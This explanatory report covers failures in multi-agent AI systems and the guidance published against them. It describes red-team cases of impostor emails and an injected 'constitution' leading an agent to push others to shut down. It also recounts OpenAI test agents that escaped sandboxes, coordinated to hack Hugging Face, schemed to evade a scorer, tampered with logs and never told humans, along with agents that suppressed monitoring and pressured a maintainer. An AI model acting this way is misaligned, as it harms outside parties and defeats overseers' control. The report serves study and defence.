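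An agent can do well on both tests if it considers why a report differs from the others. The lying scout contradicts agents that have seen the same road, whereas a private fact concerns something the others had no chance to see. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model doesn't have to give up one skill to gain the other. Anthropic compares this with human institutions such as courts, which give less weight to witnesses with something to gain but still protect a lone witness. Agents have few such institutions and often have no reputation to lose.

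Agreement between copies can also create false confidence. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small set of agents running OpenClaw. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and access to a shared chat server. One researcher emailed two agents running Claude Opus 4.6, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts.

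Both agents correctly rejected the story, but they checked it by asking the owner's chat account, one of the accounts the impostor had supposedly taken over. If the story had been true, the impostor could have given the same reassuring answer. The agents then treated each other's agreement as further confirmation, though both had relied on the same flawed check.

Copies of one model don't always act alike, and one can correct another. On another occasion, a researcher separately asked the same two agents to move a file. One refused and the other did it. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, the agent that had refused warned the other that the requests looked like manipulation, and the other decided to stop complying with them.

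Sharing can also spread bad advice. A stranger persuaded another agent, Ash, to store a link to a "constitution" that the stranger could edit, and later added harmful rules to it. Ash followed them, tried to get other agents to shut down, and sent the link to another agent without being asked. However, an agent in the study refused to post a disguised message designed to spread from agent to agent. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find which failures were possible, so these cases don't show how common each failure is.

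### A conversation that lasted nine days

The study also tested whether agents could get stuck in a loop. The idea came from a false alarm, in which two agents seemed unable to stop replying to each other and their worried owner took one down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop with Ash and Flux, two agents that both ran Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

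They made four attempts. In the first, a researcher who owned neither agent asked Ash to keep checking its files until they stopped changing. Ash waited about three minutes, found no further changes and stopped. In the second, Ash had to record the time of each check in the file it was checking. It set up two background programs with no end condition, reported that the job was complete and left them running.

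In the third attempt, Ash and Flux compared notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. Ash worked out what was happening but did nothing about it. Flux ended the exchange after about six minutes.

The fourth attempt produced the loop. The researcher told both agents that whenever one posted a message, the other should reply with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They also took on a project nobody had asked for, a protocol for coordinating agents. Flux scheduled a task to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

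The loop used only about 7,000 tokens a day at most. The independent agents in Anthropic's search for security flaws used about a hundred times the loop's total. The same instruction would use far more tokens if it reached many agents or if each reply set off a large task.

The loop is not good evidence that identical models are especially likely to get stuck. Both agents followed the researcher's instruction, which required a reply to every message and set no end point, so two different models that obeyed it would have kept going too. Ash's first task had an end point, and Ash stopped when it got there. Each reply in the loop was acceptable on its own, which makes the loop more like the triple refund than the fight over the backend.

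The agents in the study followed most harmless-looking requests from strangers. A rule that only an owner can start an open-ended task would have prevented this loop, but an owner could easily give the same instruction by mistake. A limit on the number of replies would stop the loop in either case.

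## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. Unlike the researchers in most of the experiments so far, OpenAI did not want its agents to interact. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages anyway, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had hijacked the agents, and no person had told them to attack the company.

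All three failures from the office example occurred in this case. Agents adopted goals from one another as if they were ordinary assignments, requests for help escalated into a break-in, and agents that arrived later picked up plans and mistakes from shared notes.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's explanation and comes with a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what an outside team found in the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

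### From an impossible task to a break-in

In each task of the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw can't be used this way. The test's creators estimate that this affects 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

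All the agents could install software from the same internal service, which did not isolate its users from one another. On 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible noticed other agents using the service and left a message there asking for ideas. Others found the message and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became the main message board. By 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

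Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether an agent had used the intended flaw. But the paper that introduced ExploitGym describes such a check, so the agents assumed that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail them. They spent the next few days trying to get around the check.

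The agents turned to Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other attempts at ExploitGym, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their work to join in. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

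Many of the agents, including the eleven that had done the most to coordinate the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

### Assignments without an attacker

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger reasoning budget. It began to organise the others, though nobody had put it in charge. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere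 from about 15 to 50 per cent.

This resembles a cascading goal hijack, except that the agents receiving new goals knew where they came from. The payments agent in the office can't tell that an outsider invented the bill, but the assignments on the board came openly from other agents, which had no authority to give them. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face because its user had asked it to attack only the test software. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

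The agents had no permission to be on Hugging Face's servers, but they developed rules for which of them could decide what. They could claim a file, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. Before restoring a shared file whose owner had gone quiet, one agent announced a countdown and waited for objections. The owner later thanked it. Another agent gave the board about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then took the silence as consent.

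Any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and the board collected 429 signed messages. Signing was a sensible answer to impersonation, but it had the same limit as the signatures Paul and Nandy tested. A valid signature could show which agent had given an order but not whether that agent had the right to give it, and no agent had the right to order an attack.

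### Why so many joined

Other agents started the attack on Hugging Face, and the coordinator later sent some assignments but did not lead it. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part until an agent confirmed that the method for reading files worked. Soon afterwards the share passed 90 per cent, although some of these agents may have helped only briefly.

Wijk and colleagues had AI models examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons.

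| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To get shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the software under test | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

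Orders and loyalty rank low on this list. Nearly every agent wrote that it hoped to learn something that would help with its own task, and only a quarter mentioned an assignment. Hundreds of agents were stuck on the same kind of problem when one of them found what looked like a way past it. About 95 per cent of those in the attack also ran on the same unreleased model, so they were likely to draw the same conclusion when they learned of the discovery. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and the reason an agent wrote down may not be why it acted.

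Helping others mattered more in the rest of the board's work. Some experiments could reveal something about the scorer but would probably end the run of the agent that volunteered. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. When one volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours, another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would save "hundreds", and the volunteer decided to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that benefited from the shared work while leaving it to others and concentrating on their own tasks.

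Many of the agents knew that the attack was wrong, or at least outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues checked a set of transcripts for agents that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the test, and found none.

The board strongly influenced the agents, but a few resisted it. One agent worked out that another was probably responsible for some malicious files on Hugging Face, called this malicious activity in its reasoning, and decided to stay away from it. OpenAI found others that disengaged after reading the board, and some that tried to stop the transfer of private data.

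Other agents objected to a particular tactic but continued the attack. One agent asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner to request access. The agent that had found the login details and the first way into Hugging Face vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the email was never sent.

No agent reported the attack to a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone but did not look for one. Another agent, alarmed by a private key in some logs, called for urgent containment on the message board, as if the board were the proper authority. Agents that refused to take part reduced the number of attackers but did not warn OpenAI or Hugging Face.

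### The board as shared memory

An agent's run ended when its budget ran out, and sandboxes sometimes reset, which wiped the agent's recent memory. The board persisted through both, and one agent found messages there that it had written but could not remember sending.

The founder used the board to hand over its work. When the future coordinator introduced itself, the founder saw that the coordinator had the same task and more budget, and sent it a file of notes. The coordinator read the notes and crossed off a check that the founder had already made. This saved effort, but the founder also passed on its belief that the scorer was strict about how an agent got the flag.

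That belief came from a reasonable reading of the published test, and nobody had planted it. It still had the same effect as a poisoned memory, because later agents adopted it and based their plans on it. Under this belief, an agent that had seen a calculated flag expected the scorer to fail it whatever it did next, so it thought it had little to lose by volunteering for a risky experiment.

Agents did correct some mistakes on the board. One agent predicted the next wave of sandbox resets from very little evidence, and others rejected the prediction when the wave didn't arrive on time. The belief about the scorer was much harder to test because scoring happened only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down, when it could no longer report back. Some agents left small programs running to send information about the scoring, but these never revealed that the scorer lacked the check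 the agents feared.

Agents had used a board like this before. OpenAI traces the practice to May, when an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the software service asking whether anyone else had it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own. By early July, the agents' traffic had brought the service down, and OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the service. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and the new board appeared a day later.

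The agents' tendency to leave notes remained after the notes were erased. The unreleased model was partly trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels. A new copy of the model could therefore start leaving notes without having read any. In that case there is no stored note to delete, and a defence that checks only stored text would miss the problem.

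On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model regained administrator access to the service by using text that earlier agents had left in its storage. They could do this without having interacted with the earlier agents or sharing a model with them.

Anderson suggests that clearing boards could favour groups that are more persistent and better hidden, because those groups survive. A single board that grew back is weak evidence for this. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents on it put little effort into hiding from people. They aimed most of their deception at the scorer and at automatic security checks.

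### Was any single part at fault?

Several parts were at fault, even though the attack depended on multiple things going wrong together. Some of those parts would probably have prevented the attack if they had worked.

The agents were motivated by the impossible tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had solved make up 22 per cent of the test, but OpenAI found that they account for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. Agents also became more likely to take part the longer they reasoned, and OpenAI had given some of them far larger budgets than its customers can use. But difficult tasks are common in testing, and a model that tries to break into another company when it gets stuck is itself flawed.

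Isolation failed in two ways. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face by finding and exploiting unknown security flaws, which a careful operator could have missed. They could also leave messages for one another using only the permissions that OpenAI had given them for installing software, because nothing in that part of the system kept them apart.

The agents also ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because a test of hacking skill can't measure much with them on. Anderson also mentions reduced refusals, but Wijk and colleagues report that neither of the models involved had been trained never to refuse. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its ordinary product set-up and system prompt could make agents more than 100 times less likely to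 attack infrastructure outside their task. This is a very large effect for a change that doesn't alter the model, but no outside team has reproduced it yet.

OpenAI has monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they did not run on these tests. Anderson writes that OpenAI disabled monitoring intentionally, while OpenAI describes a failure to extend it to all internal tests. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate could be optimistic, since OpenAI made it afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

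An alert might not have been enough, either. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents using the software service as a message board. The on-call response staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The people who led the response to the July outage did not know how significant the board was. OpenAI had the relevant facts more than once before the attack, but they did not reach anyone who both understood them and could stop the tests.

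The role of training is the hardest part to assess. OpenAI trains its models to hand work to sub-agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. It believes the unauthorised messages began when its models generalised from this training. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the unreleased model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. It also found more frequent probing of out-of-bounds systems, and training had rewarded some of this probing. These trends fit OpenAI's explanation but can't confirm it, because OpenAI has not described a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the sub-agents.

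The incident only partly fits the idea of an emergent harmful sequence. The early steps, such as asking for help and sharing notes, would look harmless in many systems. But using other people's login details to enter a company's servers would not look harmless, and an observer could have spotted it by watching one agent, which was not true of the three refunds.

Working as a group made the attack much larger and probably more capable. Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone. But they say it's hard to tell how much the coordination helped overall, because the agents also distracted one another and never found the general way to cheat that they were looking for.

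### Corrupted by the group, or already inclined to cheat?

The agents on the board behaved badly, but it's unclear how much the board changed them. It may have drawn in agents that would otherwise have stayed within their tasks, or gathered agents that were already trying to cheat. Anderson thinks contact with the group made the agents behave worse, but also points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way round its task.

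There is good evidence that agents were already inclined to behave this way. On 8 May, before the first note asking for help, an agent whose spreadsheet task was blocked tried to break through to the internet. A few days later, another used a stranger's exposed login token to search for a missing file on Hugging Face. The agents that found the board in July were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, mostly with tasks that no model had solved.

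The word "inclined" could mislead here, because most of these agents were copies of one model and did not start out with different characters. At first they differed mainly in their task and budget, so the board probably gathered agents whose situation pushed them towards cheating. A copy given a solvable task might have caused no trouble.

The jump from 20 to over 90 per cent took place largely among agents that were already on the board, so the way they had found it can't explain why they changed course on 11 July. The board may have corrupted them, but they had also just learned there about a method that worked. An agent that had been willing to attack Hugging Face all along, and lacked only the means, would have joined at the same moment.

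The clearest signs of corruption are in the reasoning of individual agents. The agent that hesitated until another wrote "GO" already had the means to act, and the message gave it permission. Others cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue, or gave up their own chances for the group. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect when models inherited a harmful job. Nobody knows how many of the 700 agents reasoned this way.

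To separate these explanations, researchers could give copies of the same model the same tasks in a closed imitation of the internet, with a fictional company to attack. They would assign each copy at random to one of three conditions, so that whether it found the board would not depend on whether it was looking for ways to cheat.

| What the agent finds | What its behaviour would show |
|---|---|
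| Nothing from other agents | How often it attacks by itself |
| A working method, with no sign of other agents | How much the opportunity adds |
| The same method, in messages from agents already attacking | How much the group adds |

If attacks were about as common in the third condition as in the second, the real board mainly brought together and equipped agents that were already willing to attack. If they were much more common in the third, the agents' messages changed what other agents were willing to do. The researchers should use solvable tasks as well as impossible ones, to see whether a board can draw in agents that have no reason to cheat. They could also vary the messages, for example by adding some from agents that refuse.

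Outsiders can't run this test on the model that mattered most, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted that unreleased model after the incident. Wijk and colleagues never got to query it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, is publicly available and would be a reasonable substitute. To test the role of sub-agent training, OpenAI would have to retrain a model without it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had asked for this kind of access before its investigation began, including running every model involved and searching the training data. METR also wanted tests in which developers remove part of the training data to see what changes.

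For now, a mixture seems most likely. Stuck agents found the board because they were looking for a way to cheat, and they then got a method, a plan and sometimes an excuse from it.

### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The later break-in at OpenAI's own systems was also out of scope.

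The investigators received better evidence over three visits to OpenAI's offices. After the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which a check by OpenAI suggested covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. To test how complete the combined set was, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board and traced 93 of them to the exact step at which an agent had written them. They estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. Some agents had also tampered with the records of their own actions, apparently in small tests, and the investigators can't rule out changes they missed.

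Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. These AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had sent malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the board had approved the move. Wijk and colleagues warn that they may have judged the agents too charitably or overestimated their teamwork.

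OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Critics argue that an investigation isn't independent if its subject can edit the findings, choose the questions and decide whether the investigators may return. Wijk and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say fear of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They also say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where they note it.

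The basic facts are fairly certain, because the two accounts agree on them and the board survives as a record. The agents' motives are less certain. OpenAI says that looking for solutions online was a main motive. Wijk and colleagues classified 100 agents and found that about 60 per cent mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. An agent looking through old records might have wanted to understand the scorer or to find solutions, so the two accounts may differ less than they seem to.

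### Coordination across separate tests of Mythos 5

Another case came to light on 4 August. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had been testing agents on hacking challenges with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

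In one of these actions, according to Anderson, Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Agents from separate runs also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. As at OpenAI, agents used what earlier agents had left in shared places, even though the testers had treated the runs as separate.

The attempts, made between 25 and 28 July, failed, and AISI knows of no real harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the institute saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not expected anything so severe. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent, but this rate comes from two challenges under deliberately permissive conditions and is weak evidence about ordinary use.

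The case matters for OpenAI's explanation because OpenAI did not train Mythos 5. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models to work with sub-agents too, and would find it less worrying if such training explained both incidents. Models may instead learn to seek out other agents because doing so helps them finish difficult tasks. That tendency would be harder to remove, since almost any training that rewards success could produce it.

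### The California lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company misled the public about its safety practices and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance, which cover harm to rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay a penalty of $2,500 for each violation.

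The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that's right, the July attack was the most visible of many. How serious the gap is depends on what counted as an incident, and no court has examined the figures yet.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes this reply and lists later events that the attorney general cites. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research that found that more capable models are harder to supervise.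 The October finding is directly relevant to the July incident because OpenAI responded to that incident mainly by monitoring more of its agents.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own timeline gives this some support. Its staff had seen agents use a message board in May and again in June, and on 5 July they found that agents had taken over the software service with administrator powers. Two days later, after fixing the flaws it knew about, the company restarted the tests. It could hardly have predicted that the agents would choose Hugging Face, but it could have foreseen that agents with impossible tasks would look for another way out and tell each other when they found one.

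## What published guidance tells operators to do, and how well it is supported

Three official documents published between July 2025 and August 2026 describe most of these failures and suggest measures that companies running agents can take against them. Many of the measures are based on expert judgement, and an experiment that supports a measure against one failure often gives no reason to expect that measure to work against another.

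### Who wrote the guidance

Australia's Gradient Institute published *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* in July 2025, with support from the Australian government. Reid and colleagues wrote it for risk managers, company boards and the people responsible for AI systems. It covers organisations that control all their own agents. It lists six failures: errors that spread between agents, misunderstandings, weaknesses shared by similar models, agreeing with others too readily, wrong assumptions about what other agents know, and conflicting incentives. It focuses on unreliable agents and mostly leaves out attackers. It recommends ways to find and measure failures but leaves each organisation to decide what to do about them.

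In December 2025, the security non-profit OWASP released a list of ten risks, written for people who build and defend agents. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers contributed. Four of the ten risks directly concern the failures in the office example: goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes insecure communication as unprotected messages that let an attacker pose as an agent or insert instructions, and cascading failures as errors that spread from one agent through connected workflows.

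Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that these "are not theoretical risks". They cite EchoLeak as an example of goal hijack and an attack on Google's Gemini as an example of memory poisoning. They give no examples of insecure communication or cascading failures, so their claim is better supported for goal hijack and memory poisoning, which can both happen to a single agent. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents accidentally impersonated another on their message board, a small real case of insecure communication.

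The third document, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, is a follow-up to the first. The same four people wrote it with Dustin Venini, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources paid for it. Reid and colleagues wrote it for companies, policymakers and researchers. They sort failures by how much common control exists over the agents. They also distinguish failures between agents from failures of supervision, such as being unable to trace who caused a harm. For most failures, they list possible measures and who could apply them, but prescribe none because the right choice depends on what is at stake.

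Two of the three documents therefore have almost the same authors, and the newest cites the other two. Their agreement on a measure is weaker support for it than agreement among three separate groups would be.

### One operator or several

A company that runs every agent in a group can set the agents' permissions, read all their logs and switch them off. When its agents deal with another company's, it can do these things only for its own agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish groups whose operators have agreed on common rules, as in an online marketplace, from groups of strangers on the open internet. The table shows what happens to some common measures in each case.

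| Measure | One operator | Several, with common rules | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed forms for messages | The operator designs them | Operators must also agree what each field means | Nobody has to use them |
| A full record of events | The operator can keep one | Each operator holds a part, and someone has to join the parts | The record usually stops at the company's own agents |
| Shutting agents down | Works for all of them | Each operator stops its own, and a marketplace can suspend others | Works only for the company's own |
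| Choosing different models | The operator decides | Common rules can require disclosure | The company can't verify what others use |
| Testing the whole group | Possible but expensive | Needs a joint test | Possible only with stand-ins |
| Limiting its own agents | Works | Works | Works |

Even when companies agree on a form, their agents can interpret its entries differently. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders coffee with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. Each agent follows its own conventions correctly, and software that checks for missing fields would find nothing wrong.

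Mistakes are also harder to undo. Once a supplier has shipped the goods, the buyer can't undo a mistake just by restoring an earlier state of the system and needs the supplier's cooperation. A waiting period before a deal becomes final would help but would slow down every good deal.

Some measures fail because an operator has no reason to apply them. Sellers profit when their agents keep prices high, so the marketplace has to look for collusion. Likewise, a company that tells its agents to use less of a shared resource may only leave more for its competitors, unless they are bound by limits too.

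Reid and colleagues advise a company to assume that any agent it doesn't know may be hostile. Reputation is a poor substitute for knowing who is behind an agent, because one person can run many agents that recommend each other. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. For a time, anyone could also edit existing posts there, so a post could become dangerous after passing a safety check.

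A company may misjudge which situation it is in. A customer service agent built for human customers becomes part of a larger group as soon as a customer sends an agent of their own. A company may also have full control and not use it. OpenAI operated all the agents that attacked Hugging Face but had not applied its monitoring to those tests.

### Measures on messages

Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most effective technical measures. Agents fill in a form with fixed fields instead of writing free text, and software checks that the form is complete. In their hypothetical example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The booking agent receives the request as free text, assumes that the traveller is an executive, and books business class from the wrong airport. With a form, it would find the departure airport and cabin class blank and ask for them.

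They support this with a study by Cemri and colleagues, in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. That shows how common the problem is, but not how much forms would reduce it. A form also helps only if the first agent leaves a field blank when it doesn't know the answer. In the trading pipeline that Huang and colleagues tested, the parser turned a request of unspecified type into an order to buy, and it could have entered the same guess in a form.

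Forms offer little protection against a bogus bill, which has a payee and an amount like any other. Forms with no free-text fields could block a self-copying instruction, but they would also block useful warnings, such as a note from the mail agent that a bill looks odd.

Another suggestion is to have a separate model rephrase messages before other agents read them. Reid and colleagues cite research in which this blocked many but not all hidden signals. The evidence is less encouraging for injected instructions, which usually survived being passed between agents in the *AgentWorm* tests even when agents had to rewrite them. However, the infected agents did the rewriting themselves, and a clean model might remove more. Rephrasing can also change a message's meaning, as when a summary in the *EAIR* simulations dropped the caveat about an unapproved discount.

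Lee and Tiwari found that labels naming the sender did little by themselves. Reid and colleagues recommend *taint tracing*, which tags text with its original source and keeps the tag at every step. The bill would then reach the payments agent tagged as coming from an outsider's email. Taint tracing is well established in ordinary software, but a language model can combine several sources in one sentence. The safe choice is to treat the whole sentence as untrusted, and after a few handoffs this could apply to nearly everything the agents write.

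### Measures on memory

Experiments support the advice on memory better than most of the other advice. PointGuard AI, which sells protection against memory poisoning, summarises the OWASP entry on it in *OWASP ASI06*. The summary lists several defences, including checking what an agent saves, separating different users' memories, scoring sources, letting unconfirmed entries expire and having people review risky ones.

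Gao and colleagues tested versions of the first and third, and each helped against some kinds of attack, but neither was enough alone. Separating users' memories should prevent clashes like the one over "last year" in the hospital example, but the agent could then no longer use what it learned from one user to help another. The case for expiry rests on reasoning rather than tests. A false note meant to take effect at the end of the month might expire before then, but so might genuine bank details that nobody had yet confirmed.

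It also matters where the memory goes in the context. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After a user copied a software project and approved installing its missing packages, malicious content from the project got into the agent's persistent memory, system prompt and hooks (scripts that run automatically), and stayed there across projects and restarts.

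After Cisco reported the flaw, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt. *Mind Viruses* supports this change, since it found that agents passed on an idea far more often when it was in a file loaded into the system prompt. But the change may also make the agent give less weight to a user's real preferences.

Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a free tool that records the type of source behind each memory and can restore an earlier state. The tool's benchmark contains 40 hand-picked attacks. Even a tool that caught all 40 could plausibly miss up to about 7 per cent of similar attacks, and attackers who know the tool would try different ones.

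Records of origin could help with honest mistakes too. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. Claude Sonnet found no list, but created an empty file whose name suggested it was one. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, spending more than eight hours each, while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

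A record of who created the file, and from what, would have shown that it had no source. The agents might have ignored that record too, since they ignored direct corrections. A rule that software enforces, such as refusing to treat a file without a source as evidence, would be more dependable than a label that agents can disregard.

### Measures on permissions

An agent with few permissions can do little damage even after an attacker has fooled it. The best experimental support for this comes from *AgentWorm*, where OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack completely. But a restricted agent can do fewer jobs, which may be one reason operators in that study had left such controls off.

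Reid and colleagues also recommend giving each agent in a chain less authority than the one before it, and checking that authority again before every important action. They imagine a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000, notices that the figure should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checks its limit only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A second check just before the purchase would prevent this with almost no extra work.

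The same check would let all three refunds through in the office, and only a running total would reveal the problem. A bogus bill would also pass if the check covers only whether the agent may pay bills. The check has to confirm that someone with authority wanted this particular bill paid, as Wu and colleagues propose.

A more radical design stops the language model from handling untrusted data directly. One agent writes a program for the job, and a special interpreter runs it, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks transfers to destinations that the user hasn't authorised. Reid and colleagues recommend this design mainly to prevent leaks of private data. It suits jobs that an agent can plan in advance, but it would be awkward when the next step depends on the contents of an email.

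Human approval is the usual last resort. SecureFlag, a security training company, lists it among its measures against cascading failures, along with quotas and automatic cut-offs between the agent that plans and the one that acts. Approval protects people only if reviewers have time to think about each request. If 50 agents each ask for approval ten times a day, one reviewer working eight hours has less than a minute per request.

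Reid and colleagues suggest reserving human review for risky actions and testing the reviewers by slipping known errors into their queue. A company can compare how many of these errors reviewers catch at normal speed with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. This lets the company measure reviewers' performance instead of guessing at it, but doesn't by itself make approval safe.

Agents also need a reliable way to stop. Sub-agents may keep running after their orchestrator shuts down, so Reid and colleagues recommend sending them the shutdown signal too and giving every agent a time limit. A time limit would have ended the background programs that Ash set up in *Agents of Chaos* and left running indefinitely, but it would also interrupt some long jobs that were going well.

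### How many agents, and how different

The simplest advice from Reid and colleagues is to consider whether a job needs autonomous agents. A fixed series of steps is less flexible, but it gives errors fewer ways to spread. They also cite evidence that agents added to check the work can be unreliable. In a study of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, a bad first plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. An operator might therefore gain more from improving the planner than from adding a second critic.

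If several agents vote or check each other, the guidance recommends using different models. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to be wary of agreement even between different models, so using different models is only a limited remedy.

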